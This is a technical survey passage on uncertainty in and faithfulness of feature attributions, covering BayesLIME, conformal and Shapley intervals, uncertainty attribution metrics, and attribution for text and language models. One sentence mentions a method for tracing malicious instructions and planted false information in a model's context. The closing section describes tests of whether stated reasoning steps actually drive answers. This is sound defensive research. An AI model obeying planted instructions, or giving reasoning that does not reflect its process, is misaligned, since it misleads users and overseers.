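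In one example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, LIME ranked the features differently with 100 copies than with 2,000. The intervals from 100 copies overlapped, so a reader would have had reason not to trust the order. With 2,000 copies, the intervals were narrow enough to show that the feature "female" mattered most.

The intervals also indicate how many more copies to generate. After $S$ initial copies, the number still needed is

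$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted average squared error of the fit, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight, and $W$ is the distance from the score to either end of the 95% interval. The 4 appears because each feature is on half the time, so its on–off value has a variance of ¼. With $s^2=0.05$, $\bar\pi=0.5$, $W=0.05$ and $S=200$, another 415 copies would do. Halving $W$ raises this to about 2,260. For pictures of a handwritten 4, the requirement ranged from 200 to 20,000 copies at the stricter settings, so a fixed default is wasteful for some pictures and inadequate for others.

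Slack and colleagues also favor copies for which the current fit's predictions are least certain. On pictures of French bulldogs, the explanation stabilized after a couple of hundred runs of the model, compared with more than 1,000 when copies were chosen at random.

To test the intervals, they computed each one from 100 copies and checked how often it contained the score computed from 10,000. BayesLIME's intervals contained that score between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time across 13 groups of data, close to the intended 95%. BayesSHAP was less reliable, ranging from 87.9% to 98.4%, with four groups below 90%.

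This is good evidence about sampling error, but the reference value came from the same explainer, with the same weights and the same way of removing features, so an explainer that was consistently wrong would also pass. For example, suppose $f=x_1x_2$ is explained at $(1,1)$ and features are switched off by setting them to 0. If all copies are weighted equally, the best linear fit with an intercept gives each feature 0.5. As the number of copies grows, the intervals shrink to 0.5, yet the fit is still off by 0.25 on every copy. BayesLIME reports the size of $\varepsilon$, which does not shrink to zero, but it does so separately, so a user who looks only at the intervals would miss this error.

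### When other models fit just as well

A developer can measure how much attributions vary between models by explaining several models. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starts. Bayesian neural networks put a probability distribution over the weights and draw networks from it. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation by taking one trained network and switching off random units each time it makes a prediction. The developer then reports the mean and standard deviation of $e_{k,i}$, the score for feature $i$ from network $k$, over the $K$ networks.

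An ensemble includes only the models that the training procedure tends to produce. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data. Every model $wx_1+(1-w)x_2$ with $w$ between 0 and 1 makes the same predictions, and its scores at $(1,1)$ are $(w,\,1-w)$. If the training procedure penalizes large weights, it picks $w=0.5$ every time. Both features then score 0.5 across the whole ensemble, although equally accurate models can give either feature any score from 0 to 1.

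The alternative is to report the whole range over models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal R}\phi_i(f,x),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R}\phi_i(f,x)\Big],\qquad \mathcal R=\{f: L(f)\le L_{\min}+\epsilon\}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on the data and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Such a range has no confidence level, because the models aren't assigned probabilities. It also depends on which models are candidates. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that linear classifiers may all agree about a point far from any data, while more flexible ones disagree. In the example with two equal features, each score's range is as wide as possible, but the two scores sum to 1 for every model. This is a good reason to score the pair together, and it is consistent with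 Caraker and colleagues' theorem that a faithful and stable ranking must treat such features as tied.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers a smaller change. It computes how far the Shapley values of a decision tree or random forest could move if a few unlabelled examples landed in its leaves. Suppose a tree has two leaves of 10 examples each, with 8 positive in one and 2 in the other, and a single feature decides between them. For an input in the first leaf, the Shapley value is $0.8-0.5=0.3$. If two examples with unknown labels are added to each leaf, the first leaf's output could be anything from 8/12 to 10/12, and the second's from 2/12 to 4/12, so the score lies between 0.17 and 0.33. With 1,000 examples per leaf, the range would almost vanish. The range shows how much the score depends on leaves with few examples, but the method keeps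 the tree's splits fixed, whereas retraining could change them.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns almost any model's outputs into intervals or sets with a guaranteed error rate. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, describes the procedure for classifiers, and it works much the same way for numbers. The developer sets aside examples with known answers and records how far off each prediction is. With 19 such examples and a target of 90%, the developer takes the 18th smallest error, since $20\times0.9=18$. If that error is 0.12, every new prediction gets an interval of ±0.12. If $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and $C(x)$ the interval, the guarantee is

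$$P\big[y\in C(x)\big]\ge 1-\alpha$$

It requires only that the new example comes from the same source as the examples set aside. It works even if the model is poor, but the intervals are then wide.

The developer has no examples with known correct attributions. A long run of the explainer could replace them, as in Slack and colleagues' test, but this would calibrate only the sampling error. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) proves a lower bound on coverage for the Shapley values of whole modalities, such as the picture and the text in one input. Those values depend on a utility function, which the developer must still choose.

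The guarantee also holds only on average across inputs. If 90% of loan applicants are easy cases whose intervals are always right, and the other 10% are hard cases whose intervals are always wrong, the overall rate is still 90%. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) cites proofs that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each input from limited data without further assumptions. Readers of attributions would most want a guarantee for each input, because attributions explain individual predictions.

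### Whether the intervals contained the right value

Many developers summarize SHAP by averaging each feature's absolute scores over a dataset and drawing a bar chart. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) say in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that no method existed for putting confidence intervals on those bars, and they aim to provide one.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, does something similar for the conditional version of the Shapley value, and tests the intervals where the right answer is known exactly. The importance of a feature here is its Shapley value in a game with the payoff

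$$V(S)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(X)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\big)^2\big]$$

so a feature is important if knowing it helps to predict the model's output. Estimating the inner average from random draws creates a bias, because squaring a noisy average inflates it. If the draws have a variance of 4 and there are 20 of them, the squared gap comes out 0.2 too high on average. Gnasso splits the draws into two batches and multiplies the two gaps instead, which removes the bias because the errors in the batches are independent.

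In the simplest simulation, with 500 inputs and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of 100 repetitions. Gnasso then made the first two features correlated and ran 60 repetitions for each setting:

| Correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Coverage for $x_1$ | Coverage for $x_2$ | Coverage for an unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% | 98% |
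| 0.3 | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% | 97% |

With only 60 repetitions, the measured coverage of a correct 95% interval could easily be 90% by chance, but not 68%. The estimates are still centred in the right place, but the intervals are too narrow because the calculated standard error is too small when one feature almost determines the other. More data does not help. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when Gnasso's method assumed the wrong form of dependence between the two features. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends scoring the features as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling.

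These intervals are among the most careful available, but they fail when features are correlated, which is when people most need a warning. They also describe averages over a dataset rather than the explanation of one prediction. The simulated models were fixed formulas, so the coverage rates do not account for retraining.

### The right value of what?

A 95% interval is correct if intervals built the same way contain the target in 95% of repetitions. This requires defining both the target and the repetitions, and people disagree about what the target is for attributions.

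Another of Gnasso's simulations shows how much the marginal and conditional targets can differ. The model is $f=2x_1+x_3$, which does not use $x_2$, but $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The importance of $x_2$ is 0 under the marginal convention and 1.28 under the conditional one. The value 1.28 is the average of $4\times0.8^2=2.56$, the output variance that $x_2$ explains alone, and 0, the variance it adds once $x_1$ is known. The conditional intervals excluded zero in all 60 repetitions, while the marginal intervals did so in only 5%. With more data, the conditional intervals would narrow around 1.28 and the marginal ones around 0, so each would exclude the value that is correct under the other convention.

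An interval for an attribution can be correct only if the target is stated. For example, the marginal Shapley value of income for one applicant, under the current model and with a given set of 1,000 background applicants, is a definite number, so an interval for it can be right or wrong. No interval can have 95% coverage of "the importance of income", because that phrase doesn't define a single number.

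It is better to report the scores for each baseline side by side, each with its own sampling interval, than to widen a single interval until it includes every reasonable baseline. In the running example, $x_1$ scores 3.5 with one baseline and 0 with another. A distribution that gives each baseline a probability of one half has a mean of 1.75, which is not the score for either baseline. Treating the choice as random also wrongly suggests that more data would help settle it. Sarpong and Commey ask what a distribution over attributions would mean. This example suggests that it has a clear meaning if the spread comes from samples, training runs or measurement errors, but not if it comes from not having decided which question to ask, as with the choice of baseline.

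### Attributing the uncertainty of a prediction

Uncertainty attributions score features by how much they contribute to the uncertainty of a prediction rather than to the prediction itself. One feature can contribute to both. If a model relies on floor area to price houses and is given a house far larger than any in its training data, floor area drives both the predicted price and its uncertainty.

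Researchers usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and which more data could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. For an ensemble of classifiers $h_1,\dots,h_K$, Sokol and colleagues give the standard way to separate them, using the entropy $H$ of the predicted probabilities:

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k h_k(x)\Big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k H\big(h_k(x)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\text{epistemic}$$

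The epistemic part is whatever remains. With two classes and two networks, measured in bits:

| Predicted probability of the first class | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

In the top row both networks consider the case a coin toss. In the middle row each is certain, but they contradict each other.

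*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the epistemic and aleatoric parts of a prediction's uncertainty to decide what to show people. If the epistemic part is high, the method withholds the explanation, because the model has seen too little similar data. If only the aleatoric part is high, it shows a similar example with a different label. It gives feature scores when both parts are low, because these scores tended to be less stable where the aleatoric part was high. Withholding the explanation makes sense for a patient or a loan applicant, but a developer may need it most when the prediction is unreliable, because an attribution can accurately show which features led to a bad prediction.

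Any attribution method can divide a prediction's uncertainty among the input features by treating the entropy as $f$, but the result may not explain why the model is uncertain. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 given neither of two features, 0.9 with $x_1$ alone, 0.1 with $x_2$ alone, and 0.5 with both. The Shapley values of the prediction are 0.4 and −0.4, which shows that the features conflict. The entropy is 1 bit with neither feature, 0.47 with either one alone, and 1 again with both. Whichever feature comes first lowers the entropy by 0.53, and the other raises it by the same amount, so both have a Shapley value of 0. These zeros are correct, because the two features together leave the model exactly as uncertain as it was without them. But they would not show a doctor that the uncertainty comes from conflicting features.

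The payoff can be a property of a conformal interval, such as its width, instead of an entropy. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) divides such properties among the features.

A third approach uses the spread of an ensemble's attributions. If each network's scores satisfy completeness and the networks agree on the output at the baseline, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_k\big(f_k(x)\big)=\sum_i\sum_j\mathrm{Cov}_k\big(e_{k,i},\,e_{k,j}\big)$$

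Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, follow an earlier method by Bley and colleagues and define the uncertainty attribution of feature $i$ as the diagonal term, the variance of $e_{k,i}$ over the networks. This is the same quantity that others report as the uncertainty of the explanation. Schiller and colleagues accept the double use under certain conditions, among them completeness. But leaving out the other covariances can matter a great deal, even when completeness holds:

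| Scores from two networks | Outputs | Variance of the output | Uncertainty attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) and (1, 1) | 6 and 2 | 4 | (1, 1) |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 and 4 | 0 | (1, 1) |

In the bottom row, the networks make identical predictions but attribute them to the features differently. The diagonal measures this difference well, but it can assign uncertainty to features when the prediction has none.

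### Eight metrics on wine and digits

Schiller and colleagues tested uncertainty attributions with eight metrics that cover five properties. Four of the properties come from the evaluation of ordinary attributions. They added the fifth, conveyance, which is how reliably an increase in uncertainty shows up in the scores of the features responsible for it.

- Feature flipping is a form of deletion that tracks the uncertainty instead of the prediction.
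- Repeatability compares attributions of the same input computed with different random seeds, once by cosine similarity and once by rank correlation.
- Relative input stability (RIS) is the largest relative change in the attribution for a small change in the input.
- Complexity measures how widely the scores spread over the features.
- Relative rank improvement (RRI) shifts one feature to an extreme value and checks whether it climbs in the ranking. A feature that goes from rank 8 to rank 2 scores $(8-2)/8=0.75$.
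- Uncertainty conveyance similarity (UCS) compares the attribution with a direct calculation, again by cosine and by rank.

The direct calculation for UCS assumes that small changes inside the network have proportional effects. Under dropout, a unit with activation $a_j$ disappears with probability $p$, so its variance is $p(1-p)a_j^2$, and the score $e_i$ should have a variance of about

$$u_i\approx p(1-p)\sum_j a_j^2\Big(\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial a_j}\Big)^2$$

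One experiment used a small network that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements, and another used a classifier of handwritten MNIST digits. Each had five rounds of training, with 100 test examples per round. The table shows the wine results with Monte Carlo dropout. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network and divides it up at each layer.

| Metric | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Sampled Shapley | LIME |
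|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Repeatability, cosine (higher) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Repeatability, rank (higher) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| RIS (lower) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity (lower) | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| RRI (higher) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
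| UCS, cosine (higher) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| UCS, rank (higher) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Schiller and colleagues expected sampled Shapley values and LIME to do badly because their random sampling adds variance unrelated to the ensemble. The results fit this well. The complexity of the sampled Shapley attributions is 2.38, almost the maximum of $\ln 11\approx2.40$, so the variance is spread nearly evenly over the 11 features. The order of nearly equal scores is random, which explains a rank repeatability of almost zero. Cosine similarity hardly changes when nearly equal scores switch order. For example, the vectors $(1,\,1.1,\,0.9)$ and $(1.1,\,0.9,\,1)$ have a cosine of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −0.5. Anyone who uses the spread of sampled scores to measure disagreement between models first has to subtract the sampling error.

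Two of the metrics hardly penalized this noise. Feature flipping scored the almost random ranking only about 9% worse than the others. RIS ranked sampled Shapley values first, probably because evenly spread noise prevents tiny scores, which make relative changes very large.

A climb and a fall of the same size don't cancel in RRI, so its values need a reference point. Going from rank 8 to rank 2 scores 0.75, but the reverse scores −3. With 11 features, shuffling the ranks at random would give an average of about −0.65, and moving every shifted feature to the top would give 0.73. By this measure, the gradient-based methods are almost perfect and sampled Shapley values are close to chance. But part of the gradient-based methods' success follows from their formulas. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the feature's distance from a baseline, so an extreme value raises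 the variance of the attribution even if the networks disagree no more than before.

On the digits, the methods got similar results and RRI was negative for all of them. Schiller and colleagues could not tell whether the attributions or the metric caused this. Dropping random weights instead of units improved feature flipping results on both datasets. However, they dropped weights only in the last layer, whereas dropout affected several layers, so the two aren't directly comparable.

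The two measures of conveyance, RRI and UCS, had correlations close to zero across examples. Schiller and colleagues conclude that they measure different aspects of it. The result could also mean that conveyance is not yet a single property. RRI checks whether the attribution matches where the experimenter expects uncertainty to come from, and UCS checks one calculation of the variance against another. A method could pass both checks without showing a user which measurement to repeat.

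### Forty-six papers and few users

*Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that combines explanations with uncertainty. The survey began with 184 papers from two databases and kept 46 that built a measure of uncertainty into the explanation or discussed doing so. Bayesian methods were the most common, appearing in 17 papers, and calibrated and conformal methods have become more prominent since 2024. The search covered only peer-reviewed work up to April 2025, so it misses most recent studies of coverage.

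In the survey's coding, ten of the 46 papers leave the type of uncertainty unclear, including Slack and colleagues' paper on BayesLIME. Some of the others treat any variance as uncertainty. Löfström and colleagues ask whether a chart of a feature's value with its variance is an uncertainty-aware explanation or just a description of the data.

Most of the papers evaluate the model more than the explanation. They report the model's accuracy or F1 score, or check whether the explanation stays the same after a small change. High accuracy is not evidence that an interval around an attribution has the right width, and an explanation can be stable even if its interval misses the right value. The papers use measures such as coverage and calibration error inconsistently. Only a few, mostly in healthcare and human–computer interaction, consider the people who would read the explanations, and these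 often rely on experts' comments. Slack and colleagues had 31 people try to recognize digits after hiding the regions that LIME or BayesLIME ranked highest, but this did not test whether an interval helps anyone.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, did show uncertainty attributions to doctors. Their method trains a decoder to rebuild the input from the network's internal representation and scores each feature by

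$$\zeta_j=|x_j-\hat x_j|\cdot\frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_l|\phi_l|}$$

where $\hat x_j$ is the rebuilt value and $\phi_j$ the feature's attribution for the prediction. A feature therefore scores high if the network relies on it and represents it poorly. For a 71-year-old man whom the model wrongly classified as having lung cancer, the total was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the field "smoker". An oncologist commented that a yes or no was not enough, and that one would have to know how much he smoked.

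Five medical experts then judged nine classifications of blood cells. When they saw only the prediction and its overall uncertainty, they agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses about wrong predictions. Seeing which parts of the image caused the uncertainty tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. Confidence rose in four of those responses, and each time the expert explained that the highlighted regions matched their own doubts. Five experts are too few to measure the effect reliably, but their responses show how a plausible uncertainty attribution can make a wrong prediction more convincing.

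## Experiments on text and language models

Pixel values and incomes are numbers, so a tester can move one gradually towards a baseline. Words have no such scale, so integrated gradients has to work on their embeddings instead. Removing a word causes a different problem, because the remaining words may not form a sentence, or may form one with a different meaning.

### Four ways to remove "not"

Take the review "The film was not good", which a classifier labels negative. To find out how much "not" mattered, a tester has at least four options:

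| What replaces "not" | What the model receives | Question behind the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "The film was good" | What would it predict for the shorter sentence? |
| A mask token, which some models learn as the sign for a hidden word | The sentence with one word hidden | What does it predict if it knows that a word is there, but not which? |
| A padding token, which normally fills up short texts to a fixed length | The sentence with an empty slot | What does it predict if that position holds no word? |
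| A plausible substitute | "The film was very good" | What would it predict if the writer had chosen another word? |

Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.90 for the original text and 0.05 after deleting "not", so "not" scores 0.85. Replacing "not" with a mask token may give a probability of 0.40, between those for "very" and "not", which lowers the score to 0.50. Replacing it with "very" might give a score of 0.88, but "never" would also fit and would give a score close to zero.

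Negation also shows why scoring each word separately can mislead. Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.5 with neither "not" nor "good", 0.6 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "good" alone and 0.9 with both. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of 0.1 and 0.8, or 0.45. The value of "good" is the average of −0.4 and 0.3, or −0.05, so "good" seems almost irrelevant, although it has a large effect with or without "not". The phrase "not good" scores 0.4 when treated as a single feature.

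The choice of replacement affects which attribution methods do well. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) warns that tests with a padding token favour methods that pick words whose meaning is far from that token's. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared four replacements in models that generate text: substitutes from a second language model, mask or unknown-word tokens, deletion, and a setting that makes the model ignore the word. For general instruction-following models, only the substitutes kept the text in-distribution. Models fine-tuned for the task handled all four better. Attribution methods were ranked consistently when substitutes were used, but the rankings were quite different with the other replacements.

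Substitutes therefore look like the safest choice for an off-the-shelf model, but they can restore the meaning the test was supposed to remove, as "never" does here.

### ERASER and softer removal

*ERASER*, which introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, gathered seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that justify each answer. Researchers could therefore compare an attribution with people's choices as well as with the model's behaviour. The average text length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, to almost 4,800 in Evidence Inference, which uses clinical trial reports. The models are those of 2019, and the attributions include attention weights, which a network uses to mix information from different words.

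| Dataset | Measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| | Agreement with people (higher is better) | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |
| Evidence Inference | Comprehensiveness | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| | Sufficiency | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
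| | Agreement with people | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

On the trial reports, attention agreed with people far better than the other methods, but removing its top-ranked words had no more effect than removing random ones. By these measures, attention was plausible but not faithful. But the classifier was poor, with an F1 score of 0.43, and its output hardly changed whichever words were removed. On the other six datasets, LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These tests favor LIME because it also computes its scores by removing words.

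The ERASER paper described how to measure faithfulness as an open question, and called its leaderboard a "results board" to avoid privileging any one metric. The field had still not settled on a metric by 2024, when *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found that researchers typically each use a single test, which often makes their results incompatible.

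One weakness of ERASER's metrics is that they remove a word completely or not at all, and treat all the selected words alike. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* instead erases part of every word's embedding $x_i$:

$$x'_i=x_i\odot e_i,\qquad e_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of random ones and zeros, and each entry is 1 with probability $q_i$. For sufficiency, $q_i$ is the word's attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1. For comprehensiveness, $q_i$ is one minus the score. If a word scores 0.8 and its embedding has 768 numbers, the sufficiency test keeps about 614 of them and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 154. Neither test requires choosing how many words to select.

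The softened metrics had higher diagnosticity than the originals in 16 of 18 comparisons, but on average they still rated a real attribution above random scores only about half the time. Softening also changed how methods ranked, with DeepLIFT, one of five methods, beating random scores most often under softened comprehensiveness but second least often under the original. A partly erased embedding matches no word, so the input is still unlike real text, though perhaps less so. *Noiser* (2025), an attribution method for large language models that uses limited amounts of noise, nevertheless takes the sum of the two softened metrics as its faithfulness score.

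### Teaching a model to read masked text

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) change the model instead of the metric. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 16 classification datasets. They hid a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. Accuracy on ordinary text did not fall, but training took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

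To check that masking was now in-distribution, they first masked every word. A model with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the new models roughly matched that baseline. They also compared the network's internal activity on masked test texts and masked validation texts. With the new training, this comparison showed almost no sign of unusual inputs, apart from a few datasets at full masking. This doesn't prove that the inputs were in-distribution, but few studies of removal metrics check for this at all.

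The faithfulness test masks the top-ranked tenth of the words, recalculates the attribution and repeats until no words remain. Recalculation is needed because a word may become important only after its duplicate is masked. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the area for an ideal ranking that immediately reduces accuracy to the fully masked level. SST2 contains film reviews, and bAbI-2 contains short artificial stories with questions.

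| Attribution | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the best masking order | 187 | 139 |
| Occlusion, with signs | 171 | 136 |
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 106 | 136 |
| Occlusion, absolute values | 55 | 96 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 45 | 98 |
| Gradient (size only) | 40 | 96 |
| Gradient × input, with signs | −12 | 66 |

Scores can exceed 100 because signed attributions separate the words that support a prediction from those that oppose it. Masking only the supporting words can push the model to the opposite label, which is worse than having no information.

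F-Fidelity also fine-tunes on random gaps, but it tests a separate copy of the model. Here a developer can deploy the tested model itself, which makes the results easier to use. The ranking still favours methods that mask words themselves, and the search in the top row directly optimizes the score. Masking also helps answer only one of the four questions about "not". The method does not carry over directly to models that generate text, because they don't learn a mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest training such models with random masks, or telling an instruction-following model that parts of the text are redacted.

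### Which part of an answer to explain

With a classifier, $f(x)$ is usually the probability of a label. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and an attribution could explain one token, a sentence or the whole answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the usual formula for the probability of a whole answer $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ to a question $q$ with context $c$:

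$$p(y\mid c,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid c,q,y_{<t})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over tokens. A passage's score is how much this sum falls when the passage is removed.

In a long answer, this sum can hide a passage's effect on the part that a reader cares about. Suppose an answer has 41 tokens, one of which is a date. Without passage A, the probability of the date falls from 0.8 to 0.1, which lowers the sum by 2.1. Passage B affects only the style. Without it, the probability of each of the other 40 tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.8, which lowers the sum by 4.7. Passage B therefore ranks above passage A for the whole answer, even though only passage A affects the date.

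Measuring the change in free text is also difficult. A tester can compare log-probabilities, but commercial services may not provide them. A tester can also compare the wording of the old and new answers, but different wording can have the same meaning ("It opened in 1889" and "The opening took place in 1889"), and changing one digit, from "1889" to "1899", gives a different answer. Trinh and colleagues check whether the new answer is correct, which works for multiple-choice questions but is harder for an essay.

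Sampling adds noise to experiments that remove a word from the prompt and check whether the continuation changes. If the next word is "hungry" with probability 0.55 and "tired" with probability 0.45, two runs on the same prompt differ $1-(0.55^2+0.45^2)$, or 49.5%, of the time. A different continuation after removing a word is therefore almost no evidence that the word mattered. Researchers usually fix one answer and track its probability, or make the model always pick the most likely token. The attribution then explains only one of the answers the model might have given.

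### Seventeen challenges, two years on

Amara and colleagues listed 17 challenges for attributions of generated text. One is that tokenizers split words, so "Himalayas" becomes "Himal" and "ayas" and gets two scores. Another is how to compare explanations of "After dinner, they are not hungry" and "After dinner, none of them is hungry". The negation should matter equally in both, but its form and position differ.

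Later work has dealt with some of the 17, often by avoiding the problem:

| Challenges | Where they stand |
|---|---|
| Choosing replacement words; keeping altered text in-distribution | Partly solved. A second language model can write substitutes |
| Randomness in sampling | Avoided by fixing the answer. Attributions that cover the range of likely answers are still rare |
| Words split into several tokens | Avoided when the features are sentences or passages |
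| Turning scores into a selection of words; choosing the cut-off | Avoided in softened metrics, but a reader who wants a short explanation still needs a cut-off |
| Judging how much a prediction has changed | Log-probability and correctness give usable measures, with no agreed threshold |
| Incomplete ground truth; deciding what counts as accurate enough | Partly addressed. Trinh and colleagues label the source of each passage, but the labels are not importance scores |
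| Choosing which tokens to explain; finding the decisive words in advance | Still mostly a matter of human judgement |
| Designing varied alterations; separating their direct and indirect effects; measuring their impact on explanations; comparing explanations of different sentences; separating grammar from meaning; building a complete benchmark | Largely open |

Researchers have made progress mostly on how to remove text and how to measure the model's response. They have made much less progress on Amara and colleagues' main proposal, which is to design, with linguists, a set of sentence pairs in which a known word determines the next one.

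### Which passage produced the answer

People often give a language model documents and want to know which of them an answer came from. Context attribution treats each document, paragraph or sentence as a feature. *TracLLM* (2025), for example, uses it to explain the probability of a given output from a long context. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attribution to trace malicious instructions and planted false information. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle. With 50 passages, leaving out each in turn takes 50 extra runs on a long prompt, and exact Shapley values would take about $10^{15}$ runs.

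Several methods reduce the number of runs. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a sparse linear model to the results, much as LIME does. AttriBoT approximates the effect of leaving out each passage, and TracLLM combines such scores with a search that narrows down the candidates. Other methods don't rely on removal. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) marks each document with its own token. As the model writes, the method uses the model's scores for these tokens to estimate which documents matter, then combines the scores for each statement. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) has the model build its answer from explicit text operations, so that every sentence has a traceable source, although the record doesn't show why the model chose that source.

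Trinh and colleagues tested how attributions change when a model has already learned the contents of a passage. They used ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar tokens. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, they combined three segments from one collection of texts with three from another. They then fine-tuned three language models on the first collection only and compared the attributions before and after.

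To compare the rankings, they used a measure that gives most weight to the top:

$$\text{Consistency}=\sum_{d\ge1}\frac{A_d}{2^{d}}$$

where $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ segments that both rankings have in common. The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six segments would average a little over 0.3, so the lowest values are barely better than chance.

The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen3-8B. The first two columns show removal tests on TyDiQA, a question-answering dataset. The third concerns the accuracy gained from the context. It is the geometric mean of the share of that gain that the top three segments recover alone and the share that is lost without them.

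| Method | Fall in log-probability, top unit removed | Prediction of random removals | Accuracy test | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 61.7 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| AttriBoT | 99.8 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| TracLLM | 50.2 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| TokenShapley | 49.8 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

AttriBoT does best when the test removes the top unit, and ContextCite does best when the test removes random sets. As with images, each method does best on the test that resembles its own procedure. Ranking the methods by accuracy gives a different order, with TracLLM first and AttriBoT last.

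Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell whether a segment's contents were already in the model's weights. They reasoned that a relevant segment with little effect must repeat information the weights already contained. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the attributions are unfaithful when the model already has the knowledge. This is too harsh for the three methods that measure the effect of removing text. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.95 before fine-tuning, but only from 0.93 to 0.95 afterwards. Its log-probability score falls from 2.25 to 0.02, and both scores are correct, since the model no longer needs the passage. The low score is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the passage does not support the answer. Trinh and colleagues themselves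 distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that affected an answer, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the text that supports it. An editor checking a citation needs corroborative attribution, but removal tests measure contributive attribution.

### Do the stated reasoning steps matter?

Many language models write out reasoning steps before they answer. These steps look like an explanation, and they are also part of the input for the rest of the model's text. Researchers can therefore treat them as features and remove or change them. Mohammadi and colleagues describe four tests of this kind: asking for the answer early, inserting a mistake, cutting the reasoning short and paraphrasing it. If inserting an error into a step never changes the answer, the answer probably did not depend on that step.

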